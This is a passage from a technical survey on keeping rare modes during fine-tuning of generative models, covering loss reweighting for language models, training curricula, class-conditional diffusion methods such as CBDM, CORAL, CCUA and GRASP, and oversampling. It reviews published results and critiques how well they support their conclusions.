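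With β = 0.8, the four logits in the earlier example change in the proportions −0.44, −0.30, +0.82 and −0.08, almost the same as under cross-entropy. The relative difference is larger for rare alternatives. When one token has a probability of about 0.9, the logit of an alternative with a probability of 0.001 falls only about a fifth as much as under cross-entropy.

TOFU, short for Tempered Focal loss, multiplies the GEM gradient by the focal weight:

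gradient for logit j = g(p)·(p̃ⱼ − qⱼ).

The weight uses the original probability p. Sharpening makes small probabilities even smaller, so a weight calculated from p̃ would overemphasize very unlikely tokens.

These losses also change the target proportions. Suppose again that 97 percent of people answer a question with yes and 3 percent with no, and that the model chooses only between these two tokens. Setting the average gradient to zero gives the share of "no" that minimizes each loss, with γ = 3 and β = 0.8.

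| Loss | Share of "no" at the minimum |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 3% |
| GEM | 6% |
| Focal loss | 28% |
| TOFU | 29% |

Of these losses, only cross-entropy is minimized when the model matches the true proportions. Fine-tuning usually stops short of the minimum, so the actual shifts should be smaller than those at the minimum. Still, a model trained long enough with focal loss or TOFU would greatly overproduce the rare answer.

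### Results for language models

Klypa and Cherednichenko fine-tuned six general language models with 8 to 14 billion parameters on Alpaca, a set of about 52,000 instructions with answers. They trained for one pass through the data, using LoRA with a rank of 16. Each model then answered 129 short questions, called Small Prompts, ten times each, and wrote ten endings for each of 100 short stories. A larger language model graded the quality of the responses from 0 to 5. The table gives the results for OLMo-2-13B, which had only been pretrained before this. Lower Self-BLEU means less repetition across responses.

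| Loss | Small Prompts: Self-BLEU | Small Prompts: quality | Stories: Self-BLEU | Stories: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 13.9 | 3.8 | 12.3 | 3.7 |
| Cross-entropy | 45.0 | 4.3 | 24.5 | 4.8 |
| Focal loss | 29.0 | 4.2 | 15.9 | 4.7 |
| GEM | 27.0 | 4.1 | 13.2 | 4.6 |
| TOFU | 21.3 | 4.1 | 11.9 | 4.6 |
| λ-PR | 3.2 | 2.3 | 3.9 | 3.0 |

On Small Prompts, TOFU recovered about three quarters of the variety that cross-entropy had removed, while quality fell by 0.2 points. It had lower Self-BLEU than cross-entropy, focal loss and GEM for all six models on both tasks. The pattern was the same after fine-tuning on a second dataset.

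λ-PR is an earlier loss that ignores tokens the model already predicts with a probability above a threshold. It weights the remaining tokens by p/(α + (1 − α)p), with a further factor that depends on the token's position in the text. With α = 0.1, the weight is 0.53 for a token with probability 0.1 and 0.09 for one with probability 0.01, so the loss nearly ignores the least expected tokens. Its responses were the most varied but often incoherent, and it lowered accuracy on factual questions. A low Self-BLEU is therefore good news only when quality holds up.

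Skobelev and colleagues found that about 3,000 examples were enough to restore the spread of survey answers, but their surveys contain many answers to each question. Alpaca generally pairs an instruction with a single answer, which may explain the drop in variety under cross-entropy.

### Do the results separate the two causes?

Klypa and Cherednichenko take the gains from focal loss as support for ignorance and the gains from GEM as support for forgetting. The results are compatible with both causes but do not separate them, and the two losses seem to do partly the same thing. On Small Prompts, focal loss lowered OLMo's Self-BLEU by 16 points and GEM lowered it by 18. If they countered independent causes, we might expect TOFU, which combines them, to lower it by close to the full 31 points that separate cross-entropy from the original model, but the reduction was 23.7 points. Multiplying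 the two reductions as proportions predicts a Self-BLEU of 17.4, also lower than TOFU's 21.3.

The formulas may explain why. Suppose the pretrained model gives "no" a probability of 3 percent and the fine-tuning sample contains only people who said yes. Every loss here is then lowest when "no" has zero probability, but focal loss moves the model there extremely slowly. When "yes" has a probability of 97 percent, the gradient of focal loss is about 9,000 times smaller than that of cross-entropy. Focal loss therefore protects what the model learned in pretraining, although Klypa and Cherednichenko chose it to counter ignorance. GEM, which they chose to counter forgetting, raises the share of rare answers in the fine-tuning data.

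Their tests of factual knowledge show no evidence of forgetting either. On multiple-choice science questions, OLMo scored 73.5 percent after cross-entropy and between 74.0 and 74.6 percent after focal loss, GEM or TOFU. On a broader test of knowledge, all four methods scored between 58.1 and 58.9 percent. These tests score only the model's most probable answer, so they would miss a loss of less probable knowledge. In Li and colleagues' own experiments, however, GEM reduced the loss of pretrained ability by 83 percent compared with cross-entropy.

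A cleaner experiment would plant one uncommon pattern in the fine-tuning data, pick another that the model learned only in pretraining, and count how often each appears in the output. Klypa and Cherednichenko looked at output probabilities when they asked a model for a whole number between 1 and 5. TOFU raised the probability of valid answers and kept the variety among them, but all five numbers were equally acceptable, so the test included no rare mode.

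### Rare modes or broader wording?

Self-BLEU also falls when a model only phrases the same answer in more ways. NoveltyBench gives better evidence because it uses a classifier to count how many of ten responses differ in substance. OLMo gave 6.5 distinct responses after training with cross-entropy, 7.7 with focal loss, 8.1 with GEM and 8.3 with TOFU, and its usefulness scores were similar. The alternatives to cross-entropy therefore widened the range of answers, not just the wording. Neither measure shows whether the extra answers match patterns in the fine-tuning data, or whether they appear in the right proportions.

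The sampling procedure makes rare modes even harder to detect. With ten responses per prompt, an answer that should appear 1 percent of the time turns up for fewer than one prompt in ten. Klypa and Cherednichenko also used nucleus sampling, which at each step keeps only the most probable tokens that together reach a probability of 0.9. In the yes-or-no example, a model with the correct proportions would never answer "no", because "yes" alone passes the threshold. At the focal loss minimum, where "no" has a probability of 28 percent, sampling would keep "no" and the model would give that answer more than nine times as often as it should, which would raise the variety measured by Self-BLEU.

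Their experiment in mathematics comes closer to measuring rare outputs. They fine-tuned three models specialized in mathematics on 100,000 worked problems and drew 16 solutions for each test problem. Coverage here is the share of problems with at least one correct solution, which differs from the coverage used for images. A model that solves a problem in 1 percent of its attempts has a 15 percent chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. At a 5 percent success rate, that chance rises to 56 percent, so coverage is sensitive to correct but uncommon solutions. These are the results for Qwen-2.5-Math-7B, with the average success rate per attempt in parentheses.

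| Test | Cross-entropy | GEM | TOFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 84.8 (54.2) | 83.2 (59.0) | 86.0 (53.8) |
| MinervaMath | 30.9 (15.1) | 34.9 (15.1) | 38.6 (14.7) |
| GSM8K | 81.7 (60.1) | 76.2 (61.5) | 88.0 (46.8) |

TOFU had the highest coverage in all nine combinations of model and test, 1.2 to 7.7 points above cross-entropy, but its average success rate was lower than cross-entropy's in eight of them. This suggests that its correct solutions were spread over more problems.

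However, the sampling temperatures differed. A lower temperature makes sampling favor probable tokens more strongly. Klypa and Cherednichenko sampled the cross-entropy models at 1.0 and the GEM and TOFU models at 0.3, because GEM and TOFU gave unstable results at 1.0. In the yes-or-no example, a temperature of 0.3 would bring TOFU's 29 percent back down to about 5 percent. The gain in coverage therefore reflects the combination of loss and temperature, and cross-entropy might also have improved with a better temperature.

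At the minimum of its training loss, a GEM model with β = 0.8 has the same probabilities as a cross-entropy model sampled at a temperature of 1.25, and changing the sampling temperature requires no new training. Klypa and Cherednichenko point out that real training stops before the minimum, so the two models will differ in practice. Comparing them at a range of temperatures would show whether GEM does better on rare answers.

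### Changing the order

A curriculum presents training examples in a planned order, usually from easy to hard. It might help rare modes, which need more training steps than common ones, by giving them more weight for part of training. But ordering examples from typical to unusual introduces the rare ones last and leaves them the fewest steps.

Recent studies have tested ordering training examples by how close synthetic images are to real ones, by the distance between source and target, by the difficulty of the examples combined with the size of the trainable part of the model, and by the similarity of the examples. Of these, only the study of synthetic and real images measured rare classes directly, and it trained a classifier rather than a generator.

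### From synthetic to real images

In *Diffusion Curriculum*, Liang, Bhardwaj and Zhou (2024) trained image classifiers on datasets where some classes have very few photographs. For each photograph of a rare class, they used Stable Diffusion to generate a series of synthetic versions by adding noise to the photograph and then denoising it while following a text prompt. With little noise, the result stays close to the photograph, while with a lot of noise it depends mostly on the prompt and is varied but less like the real data.

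Their curriculum for rare classes starts with the most varied images, moves toward those that resemble the real photographs, and ends with real photographs alone. The real photographs of rare classes stay in the training set throughout. They tested it on ImageNet-LT, a dataset of 1,000 classes with between 5 and 1,280 photographs each, and measured accuracy on a balanced test set.

| Training data | Accuracy on the rarest classes | Overall accuracy |
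|---|---|---|
| Real images only | 4.4% | 35.8% |
| Real and all synthetic images, no order | 19.2% | 39.4% |
| Order from close to varied | 18.4% | 39.2% |
| Order chosen by progress during training | 16.8% | 38.7% |
| Order from varied to close | 23.6% | 39.8% |

The synthetic images alone accounted for about 15 of the 19 points gained on the rarest classes. The order added another 4.5 points, and reversing it was slightly worse than using no order. Liang and colleagues suggest that the reverse order fits the classifier to the real distribution early and then pulls it away.

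The best order depended on the dataset. On photographs from wildlife cameras, a fixed order from easy to hard scored 35.2 on images from new locations, while mixing all the images scored 36.5. Choosing the images that produced the most progress in each stage scored 38.2. This strategy was the worst on ImageNet-LT, where the rare classes had too few images to measure progress reliably.

In the supplementary experiments of *Diffusion Curriculum*, the curriculum raised a larger classifier's accuracy on the rarest ImageNet-LT classes only from 10.1 to 13.6 percent. For the smaller classifier, combining the curriculum with a loss that reweights classes gave 21.4 percent on these classes, less than the 23.6 percent from the curriculum with the ordinary loss, although overall accuracy rose to 41.3 percent. A developer who applies both remedies therefore can't expect their gains to add up.

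If a generator were trained in the same order, the final stage on real images alone would move its mode weights toward those of the small sample and could make it start copying rare photographs. A classifier doesn't have these problems, and accuracy on a balanced test set wouldn't reveal them.

### From source to target

Thorkelsdottir and Banerjee (2026), in *Gradual Fine-Tuning for Flow Matching Models*, keep the data fixed and move the goal of training gradually from the old model to the new data. To the usual loss on the predicted velocity v, they add a penalty for departing from the pretrained model:

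L = average of ½·(‖v − v_target‖² + β·‖v − v_source‖²).

Here v_target is the velocity toward the target image, and v_source is the frozen pretrained model's prediction. For a given β, which is unrelated to the β in GEM, the best prediction is

v = v_target/(1 + β) + β·v_source/(1 + β),

where v_target now stands for the average velocity toward the target images. At β = 9, the goal is nine parts source and one part target, and at β = 1 the two count equally. Training begins with a large β and lowers it toward zero. Thorkelsdottir and Banerjee prove that the squared difference between the best prediction and the target velocity is at most β²/(1 + β)² times the initial mismatch. That is a quarter at β = 1 and less than 1 percent at β = 0.1.

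Because β ends at zero, the final objective is the same as in ordinary fine-tuning. A mode that exists only in the source therefore has no lasting protection, although it may survive if training stops early.

If training stops while β is still above zero, the penalty could blend modes rather than simply keep some of the source's, because the formula averages velocities instead of mixing images. As a simplified example with less overlap than real distributions have, suppose every source image is the number −1 and every target image is +1. At β = 1, the averaged velocity leads every sample to 0, which is in neither set. Replaying source images would instead give a mixture of −1 and +1.

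Thorkelsdottir and Banerjee found that the gradual loss made training clearly more stable when they fine-tuned a model pretrained on small everyday photographs to generate microscope images of lymph node tissue. With full fine-tuning, short-term fluctuation in FID had a variance of 99.2 under the ordinary loss and 63.1 under the gradual one. Both reached about the same final FID, but the gradual loss took more epochs. Steadier training makes a developer less likely to save the model when its quality has temporarily dipped. Rare modes barely affect FID, though, so these runs don't show whether any survived.

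They also tested modes directly, using points in a plane. They fine-tuned a model pretrained on one cluster to learn a target with two. After ordinary fine-tuning, 44.6 percent of the samples landed close to the center of the upper cluster and 39.4 percent close to that of the lower one. With the gradual method, the figures were 36.2 and 47.2 percent. Both methods produced samples near both clusters, but the gradual method divided them less evenly. The target had only two clusters and neither was clearly rare, so the test provides no evidence that a gradual transition helps preserve rare modes.

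### Adding capacity in stages

*Curriculum-DPO++* (Croitoru, Hondru and colleagues, 2026) increases the difficulty of the examples and the number of trainable weights together while fine-tuning text-to-image models with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains on pairs of images for the same prompt. Its loss falls when the model lowers its denoising error on the better image relative to the worse one, compared with a frozen copy of the original model.

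A separate scoring model first ranks the images for each prompt. Training starts with easy pairs of images, whose scores are far apart, and adds harder pairs in five stages. Only the network's innermost blocks are trainable at first, and each stage adds a pair of outer blocks. The LoRA rank also grows, from 4 to 64 in one of the models, and the method copies the learned weights into the larger matrices. Croitoru and colleagues designed this gradual growth to keep a large model from overfitting the easy pairs. The first four stages take only 1,600 of the 10,000 training steps.

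On one set of prompts, the match between Stable Diffusion's images and the text scored 0.680 before fine-tuning, 0.761 with ordinary DPO, 0.770 with ordered pairs, and 0.774 with ordered pairs and growing capacity. The gain from adding growing capacity is about as large as the variation between runs. Adding it improved a score that predicts human preference more, from 0.286 to 0.333. For another set of prompts, the published Stable Diffusion scores for both curriculum methods are identical to those for a different model, which looks like a copying error.

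All of these scores are averages over individual images, so a model could improve on each of them while generating fewer kinds of image. Preference training may even make rare modes less likely, because it lowers the probability of images that the scoring model ranks low. If the scoring model was trained on few examples of an unusual style, it may rank good images in that style last.

### When a curriculum makes a model worse

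In *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis*, Vijayakumar, Timofte and Ignatov (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to write code for small image classifiers. They ordered the reference programs by their similarity to one accurate program, measured as the share of seven-token sequences that two programs have in common. The first stage used programs with a similarity of 0.95 to 0.98, the second 0.85 to 0.95 and the third 0.30 to 0.85. After each stage, they merged the trained LoRA matrices into the model's weights and continued training from there.

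In each epoch the model wrote 15 programs, and a program succeeded if the test system could run and train it. The best success rate was 60 percent in the first stage and 33 to 40 percent in the second. At the start of the third stage, only one program in 15 (7 percent) succeeded. The base model, which had not gone through the earlier stages, reached 47 percent on the same task. Vijayakumar and colleagues then added an automatic repair that inserts two standard pieces of code when they are missing, and both models reached 53 percent.

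Their explanation is that repeated merging gradually erased the model's knowledge of the standard code that every program needs. Missing standard code caused 40 percent of the failures in the first epoch of the third stage. That stage also introduced a family of programs with different conventions, which could have contributed. In either case, the curriculum had not prepared the model for the unusual programs, and once the repair had fixed the formatting, the curriculum-trained model had no advantage over the base model.

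The gap between 7 and 47 percent is uncertain. The base model reached 47 percent in its best epoch but averaged 26 percent, while the curriculum model averaged 7 percent. Each model was trained only once, and with 15 programs per epoch, one more success raises the rate by almost 7 points. The curriculum model also recovered to a best rate of 33 percent later in the third stage, without any repair.

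Vijayakumar and colleagues also ran five of the steps in a random order. They scored each epoch by multiplying the success rate by the accuracy of the best classifier. The best epoch under random order scored as well as the best under the curriculum in two steps, better in two and worse in one. The average score over all epochs was higher under the curriculum in three steps and under random order in two. All 15 programs failed in one epoch under random order, but this never happened under the curriculum. The curriculum may therefore have made training steadier, but they tried only one random order, so the difference could be chance.

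## Conditioning the model on the rare mode

Reweighting gives rare examples a larger share of the loss, but the model still learns a single distribution in which the rare mode is a small part. With class labels, it can learn a separate distribution p(x | y) for each class y, including the rare one. Class-conditional training does this by giving the network the class of each image, usually as a trainable vector, along with the noised image and the noise level.

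### What a label changes

In the two-mode theory, the first mode's share ω affects the score only because the mode has to be inferred from the noised image. If the label already gives the mode, the tanh term becomes 1, and the score for the first mode is

score = −x/Γ + aₜμ/Γ.

The share ω no longer appears, so a conditional model doesn't have to learn how common each class is. The user sets each class's share of the output by choosing how many images of it to request. For example, to get a skin condition in 2 percent of the output, the user requests it for 20 of every 1,000 images, whatever its share of the training photographs.

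In *Contrastive Conditional—Unconditional Alignment for Long-tailed Diffusion Model*, Chen, Villa and colleagues (2025) trained plain diffusion models on CIFAR10-LT, a set of small photographs in ten classes whose sizes fall steadily from 5,000 images to 50. The FID was 27.5 without labels and 5.9 with labels and classifier-free guidance. The gap probably comes partly from the class proportions, since a model without labels reproduces the imbalance of its training set, and partly from the guidance, which needs a conditional model.

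In text-to-image models, the prompt serves as the label. For chest X-ray classes with fewer than 500 images, *TRCGL-Net* (2026) replaces fixed prompt wording with a few trained vectors.

### Why a label is not enough

All the classes still share one set of weights, and common classes supply most of the gradient. The hundred-class version of the dataset, CIFAR100-LT, has 10,847 images, with 500 in the largest class and five in the smallest. With batches of 128, only about one step in 17 includes an image of the smallest class. Over a typical run of 150,000 steps, each of its five images comes up about 1,800 times, so the model is likely to copy them.

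Sharing weights across classes also has a large benefit. In *DiffuLT*, Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained diffusion models from scratch on the CIFAR100-LT classes with at most 100 images, plus a varying share of the images from the larger classes. They generated images only for the smaller classes and used them to train a classifier. Its accuracy on those classes was 25.0 percent without generated images, 26.0 percent when the generator had trained on no images from the larger classes, and 32.8 percent when it had trained on all of them. Most of the gain came from what the generator had learned from the larger classes.

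There is also evidence that common classes interfere with rare ones. In *CORAL*, Rodriguez, Stromberg and colleagues (2025) studied the U-Net, a network used in many diffusion models. It compresses the noised image to a short list of numbers at its narrowest point, the bottleneck, and then expands it again. They passed real images through trained U-Nets and mapped the images so that those with similar bottleneck values were close together. The classes formed moderately separate clusters when the network was trained on the balanced CIFAR-10 dataset, but when it was trained on CIFAR10-LT, the clusters of rare classes lay inside those of common ones.

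When Rodriguez and colleagues trained on balanced sets with fewer and fewer images, down to 100 per class, the points scattered instead of overlapping. They conclude that imbalance contributes to the problem in addition to small class size.

This comparison depends on judging maps by eye, and such maps distort distances. The balanced sets also contained far fewer images. A cleaner test would keep the rare classes fixed and add images of common ones. Shao and colleagues did roughly this, and the rare classes benefited. Both findings can hold if images of common classes teach the network features that rare classes need but also make it harder to tell the rare classes apart.

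### Drawing predictions closer together

The earliest of these remedies, class-balancing diffusion models (CBDM), increases sharing. Qin, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Class-Balancing Diffusion Models*, start from a single denoising step, p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, y). Using Bayes' rule, they compare a model trained on imbalanced classes with an ideal one, marked with a star:

p*(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, y) = p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, y) · [p(xₜ₋₁) / p*(xₜ₋₁)] · [q*(xₜ) / q(xₜ)].

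Here q is the density of the real noised images. The last factor doesn't depend on the network's weights, so they leave it out. They move the middle factor from sampling into the training loss, which inverts it, and derive an upper bound on the result. The bound is the usual denoising loss plus a penalty on the KL divergence between denoising steps for different classes. Each step is a normal distribution with the same variance, so the divergence is proportional to a squared difference between noise predictions:

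L_r = τ·t·‖ε̂(xₜ, y) − ε̂(xₜ, y′)‖²,

where y′ is a randomly drawn class and τ sets the strength. In words, the model should predict similar noise whichever class it is told the image belongs to, especially at high noise.

The derivation wrongly treats the unconditional step p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ) as independent of the class shares. Once we include the dependence, the shares cancel, as ω did in the two-mode formula, so an exact model needs no correction. The penalty is better understood as a heuristic that helps an imperfect network share what it has learned.

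Its effect is easy to calculate if we hold the other classes' predictions fixed. The best prediction for class y is then

(prediction from the class's own images + λ · average prediction for the other classes) / (1 + λ), with λ = τ·t.

With the default τ = 0.001 and t up to 1,000, the prediction moves halfway toward the other classes at the highest noise level and about 9 percent of the way at t = 100. Applied naively, the penalty made the model ignore the label, so Qin and colleagues hold y′'s prediction fixed in the main term and add a weaker term that lets it change.

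They trained models from scratch and compared the output with the full, balanced datasets. On CIFAR100-LT, FID improved from 7.38 to 6.26 and recall from 0.52 to 0.57, with the largest gains in the rare classes. On CIFAR10-LT, FID improved from 5.76 to 5.46 and recall from 0.57 to 0.59. The strength of the penalty matters a lot. When Shao and colleagues varied it on CIFAR100-LT, FID was 7.17 without the penalty, 5.37 at the standard strength, 6.82 at twice that strength and 19.51 at five times.

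Qin and colleagues also took a model pretrained on the balanced 100-class dataset and fine-tuned it on CIFAR10-LT. Plain fine-tuning gave an FID of 5.39 and a recall of 0.58. CBDM improved these slightly, to 5.05 and 0.60, when it drew y′ in proportion to the class sizes. Drawing all classes equally often, which favors rare classes most, gave an FID of 5.90, worse than plain fine-tuning. It also caused a problem in models trained from scratch, where it made the images within a rare class more alike.

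*Synthetic Data Generation for Long-Tail Medical Image Classification* (2026) raises a further doubt. CBDM performed well on natural photographs, where classes are relatively far apart, but classes are much closer together in dermoscopy, the magnified imaging of skin lesions. If two diseases differ only in a small detail, a penalty on differences between classes may remove that detail.

### Pushing classes apart

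CORAL does almost the opposite. It passes the bottleneck values through a small extra layer to get a vector z for each image, then adds a supervised contrastive loss that raises the similarity of vectors from the same class and lowers the similarity of vectors from different classes. The total is

L = L_diffusion + λ(t)·L_contrastive, with λ(t) = 0.01·e^((1 − t/T)/τ_r),

where T is the highest noise level. With τ_r = 0.8, the contrastive loss counts about 3.5 times as much at the lowest noise level as at the highest. CBDM therefore blends classes mainly at high noise, where images have little detail, and CORAL separates them mainly at low noise, where the classes look different. The two ideas conflict less than they appear to.

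Chen and colleagues object that this kind of loss doesn't increase variety within a class, because it draws images of the same class together. This probably matters little for the rarest classes. In CIFAR100-LT, a batch of 128 contains two images of the smallest class only about once in 600 steps, so the loss mostly separates that class from the others.

Rodriguez and colleagues trained all their models from scratch:

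| Dataset | Images in rarest class | FID, plain | FID, CORAL | Recall, plain | Recall, CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, balanced | 5,000 | 3.84 | 3.30 | – | – |
| CIFAR10-LT, 100:1 | 50 | 6.17 | 5.32 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| CIFAR10-LT, 1,000:1 | 5 | 13.05 | 11.03 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| CIFAR-100, balanced | 500 | 3.91 | 2.86 | – | – |
| CIFAR100-LT, 100:1 | 5 | 7.70 | 5.37 | 0.50 | 0.59 |

These scores cover all classes together. For trucks, the rarest class of the 1,000:1 dataset, CORAL's FID was about 12 percent lower (better) than the plain model's, and CBDM's was about 10 percent higher.

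CORAL also lowers FID on balanced datasets, by nearly the same proportion as on long-tailed ones. FID fell by 14 percent on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR10-LT, by 27 percent on CIFAR-100, and by 30 percent on CIFAR100-LT. Most of the gain may therefore come from a generally better-organized network rather than from repairing the damage done by imbalance. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest fine-tuning with the CORAL loss to save computation but report no results for it.

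### Drawing labels together and images apart

Chen and colleagues combine two losses in a method called CCUA. The first draws the prediction with a label toward the same network's prediction without one:

L_align = (t/T)·‖ε̂(xₜ, y) − ε̂(xₜ, no label)‖².

The network can make predictions both with and without the label because training drops the label from a tenth of the examples, as is standard for classifier-free guidance. The factor t/T concentrates the loss at high noise. Chen and colleagues justify this by showing that images generated from the same starting noise have similar coarse structure in the first steps, whatever the label. The model can then use overall layouts from common classes when it generates a rare one.

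The second loss spreads images apart. For each image i in a batch, it takes the network's internal vector hᵢ, computed without the label and scaled to length 1, and calculates

−log( e^(1/τ) / (e^(1/τ) + sum of e^(hᵢ·hⱼ/τ) over the other images j) ), with τ = 0.1.

The loss is log 48, or 3.9, if all 48 images in a batch have the same vector, and about 0.002 if the vectors are at right angles to each other. It pushes the vectors of all the images apart, including those of images in the same class.

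Applying the second loss to vectors computed with the label would be more direct, but a network could then satisfy much of it by moving the classes apart while keeping the images within each class alike. Computing the vectors without labels prevents this, and the first loss then passes the added variety on to the labelled predictions.

The table shows FID for roughly the rarest third of the classes. Chen and colleagues trained all the models from scratch, mostly at a ratio of about 100:1.

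| Dataset | Plain model | CBDM | CCUA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10-LT | 12.25 | 10.01 | 10.03 |
| CIFAR100-LT | 17.45 | 17.36 | 16.35 |
| Places-LT | 23.7 | 26.1 | 20.8 |
| TinyImageNet-LT | 40.1 | 48.1 | 30.4 |
| ImageNet-LT | 33.9 | 32.7 | 22.5 |

CBDM's benefit did not carry over well to larger datasets, and on two of them it made the rare classes worse. Part of CCUA's advantage comes from resampling, which shows the model images of rare classes more often. Chen and colleagues used resampling on TinyImageNet-LT and ImageNet-LT. On TinyImageNet-LT, resampling alone lowered the rare-class FID from 40.1 to 33.6, while CCUA's two losses alone lowered it to 37.9. Qin and colleagues had found that full resampling worsened FID on CIFAR100-LT from 7.38 to 10.50, so how much resampling is used seems to matter.

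The gain in diversity is less clear. On ImageNet-LT at the end of training, CCUA had lower recall over all classes than the plain model (17.3 versus 18.6 percent) but higher precision (75.7 versus 70.3 percent). Chen and colleagues' best evidence of greater variety is a map of images for the class "worm" in CIFAR100-LT, which has five training images. The plain model's images clustered around those five, while CCUA's filled the space between them. This reduces copying but doesn't produce kinds of worm that lie outside that space.

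The two-mode theory also suggests a risk near the speciation time, when the image's class is settled. The prediction without a label leans toward common modes then, so the first loss could pull a rare class toward them. Classifier-free guidance amplifies the difference between the predictions with and without the label and may cancel some of this pull.

### Separate adapters for groups of classes

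All of these methods change the loss, and most of the experiments start from an untrained network. Nützel, Dombrowski and Kainz (2025), in *GRASP*, fine-tuned FLUX, a large pretrained text-to-image model, and changed which weights each example updates. Their diagnosis is that the gradients of rare and common classes point in different directions. If X is the set of examples that update certain weights, and X′ is a group within it, they measure

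consistency = g(X)·g(X′) / (‖g(X)‖·‖g(X′)‖),

where g is the dominant direction of a set's gradients. A value near 1 means that the shared updates also serve the group.

GRASP freezes FLUX and adds several sets of adapters, small two-layer networks whose output is added to that of the existing layers:

hₗ₊₁ = Fₗ(hₗ) + Aₖ,ₗ(hₗ).

Here hₗ is the input to layer l, Fₗ is the frozen layer, and k is the adapter set that a fixed table assigns to the example's label. If a router learned these assignments instead, common classes would dominate its training signal, so it might not learn to give rare classes their own adapters.

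The main dataset, MIMIC-CXR-LT, has 87,493 chest X-rays with 19 labels. Of these, 53,260 show no disease and the rarest label has 12 images, a ratio of about 4,400:1. One adapter set handles the healthy images, and three others split the 18 disease labels, each training on 9,243 to 13,484 images. The rarest label makes up 0.014 percent of the dataset but 0.13 percent of the images that update its adapter set, so the method reduces the imbalance about tenfold but doesn't remove it.

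In the table, each label counts equally regardless of size. The image retrieval score (IRS) estimates the share of real images that the generated set covers, corrected so that copying training images doesn't raise it. The first three measures use a network trained on X-rays, and the last uses a general-purpose image network.

| Fine-tuning method | Coverage | IRS | FID, X-ray features | FID, general features |
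|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 128 |
| CCUA | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 158 |
| One shared adapter set | 0.85 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 120 |
| Four sets, learned router | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 155 |
| Four sets, fixed table | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.04 | 151 |

GRASP greatly improves both quality and variety when these are measured with X-ray features. Much of the benefit comes from leaving the pretrained weights unchanged, since a single shared adapter set already provides about two-thirds of the gain in coverage. CCUA clearly helped networks trained from scratch but was no better than plain fine-tuning here, so the results for CBDM and CORAL may not hold for large pretrained models either.

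GRASP does less well when measured with general-purpose features. The version in the table had a worse FID than plain fine-tuning. Another version, with fewer but wider adapters, had an FID of 108, better than plain fine-tuning, but its coverage was only 0.23, compared with 0.91 on X-ray features.

Random groupings of the disease labels worked about as well as the original one, as long as every adapter received enough images. With one adapter set per label, the set with the least data trained on 12 images, and FID on the general features rose to 447. Splitting the labels into common, medium and rare groups left 71 images for the rare group, and FID was 318. Giving a rare class its own weights therefore takes away the help it gets from other classes, which agrees with Shao and colleagues' experiment.

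All the random groupings kept the healthy images in their own set, while the learned router always mixed them with diseased ones. The main benefit may therefore come from separating the healthy images, which make up 61 percent of the total. On ImageNet-LT, which has no such dominant group, an earlier method with a learned router did as well as the best version of GRASP. Both had an FID of 109, compared with 155 for plain fine-tuning.

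Nützel and colleagues also trained a disease classifier only on generated images and tested it on 16,506 real X-rays from another hospital system. They measured its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1. Training on GRASP's images gave scores above zero on nine of 13 labels, compared with one label for images from plain fine-tuning and three for real images. But many of the nonzero scores were below 0.02, and GRASP's average over labels was 0.077, about the same as the 0.079 from real images. For four labels, including air in the abdominal cavity, the score was zero with every method.

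### What conditioning leaves unsolved

A label can only separate a mode that someone has identified. If the label names a skin condition but not the patient's skin tone, the model still has to learn the balance of skin tones from the condition's few photographs. Adding skin tone to the label would solve this but leave even fewer photographs for each combination.

Labels that fit only a few images make copying easier, just as captions that fit a single image do. Rodriguez and colleagues trained a plain model on 50 images for each of ten classes, and its samples were nearly identical to training images, though some were mirrored. Strong guidance can make copying worse. In Qin and colleagues' experiments, a plain model with strong guidance produced very realistic images of one class that almost exactly matched a training image.

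But the information in captions also helps the model. When Nützel and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of FLUX, coverage averaged over labels was 0.70 with both text and class labels, and 0.62 with class labels alone. A caption should therefore describe features that several images share, such as the disease and the angle of the X-ray, rather than details that identify a single patient.

Borrowing from common classes can also give rare classes the wrong features. In Rodriguez and colleagues' comparison, CBDM drew tulips as small flowers on large areas of grass, a background they trace to the common animal classes. On CelebA-5, a set of faces labelled by hair color or baldness, it often produced faces whose hair did not match the label. Yet it scored better than the plain model on that dataset, with an FID of 8.74 versus 10.28 and a recall of 0.57 versus 0.52.

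Scores computed over all classes together can improve even when the model generates the wrong class, because they ignore the labels. A face with brown hair counts as a good sample even if the user asked for gray. A classifier run on the generated images would catch the mistake if it recognizes the rare class reliably, but a classifier trained on the same few examples may not.

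## Targeted augmentation of the rare examples

Reweighting and conditioning use the rare examples a developer already has, while augmentation makes new ones from them. In papers, the term can mean either enlarging the rare part of the fine-tuning set so that the generator gets better at the rare mode, or using a finished generator's images as extra training data for a classifier, such as software that recognizes a disease. Most of the published evidence comes from classifiers, and a better classifier doesn't necessarily mean a better generator.

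### Repeating the rare examples

Repeating each of the five photographs of a skin condition ten times has the same average effect on the loss as giving each a weight of ten, but the individual training steps differ. With weights, only about 6 percent of batches of eight contain at least one of the five photographs, and its gradient counts ten times as much as any other image's. Repeating the photographs raises that share to about 45 percent, and each copy counts the same as any other image. Oversampling therefore gives steadier training for the same total weight.

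Repeating rare images adds no variety and makes the model more likely to copy them. *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (2025) describes a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 with part of the set duplicated. Some of its samples were very close to the duplicated images, and the rest were new. A developer who oversamples a rare disease could similarly get new images of the common diseases but copies of the training images for the rare one.

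*Synthetic Data Generation for Long-Tail Medical Image Classification* used oversampling to fine-tune a generator on 25,331 photographs of skin lesions in eight classes. The largest class has 12,875 images and the smallest, dermatofibroma, has 239. The researchers repeated images until all the classes were equal, so an average dermatofibroma image appeared 54 times. They did not repeat every image equally often. An anomaly detector scored how unusual each image was for its class, and the number of repeats was proportional to

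e^(−|A − median A|),

where A is the image's score. An image one unit from the median gets 37 percent as many repeats as one at the median, and an image two units away gets 14 percent. This rule makes the rare class common but also makes the unusual cases within it rarer. A second filter then removed generated images that looked unlike their class.

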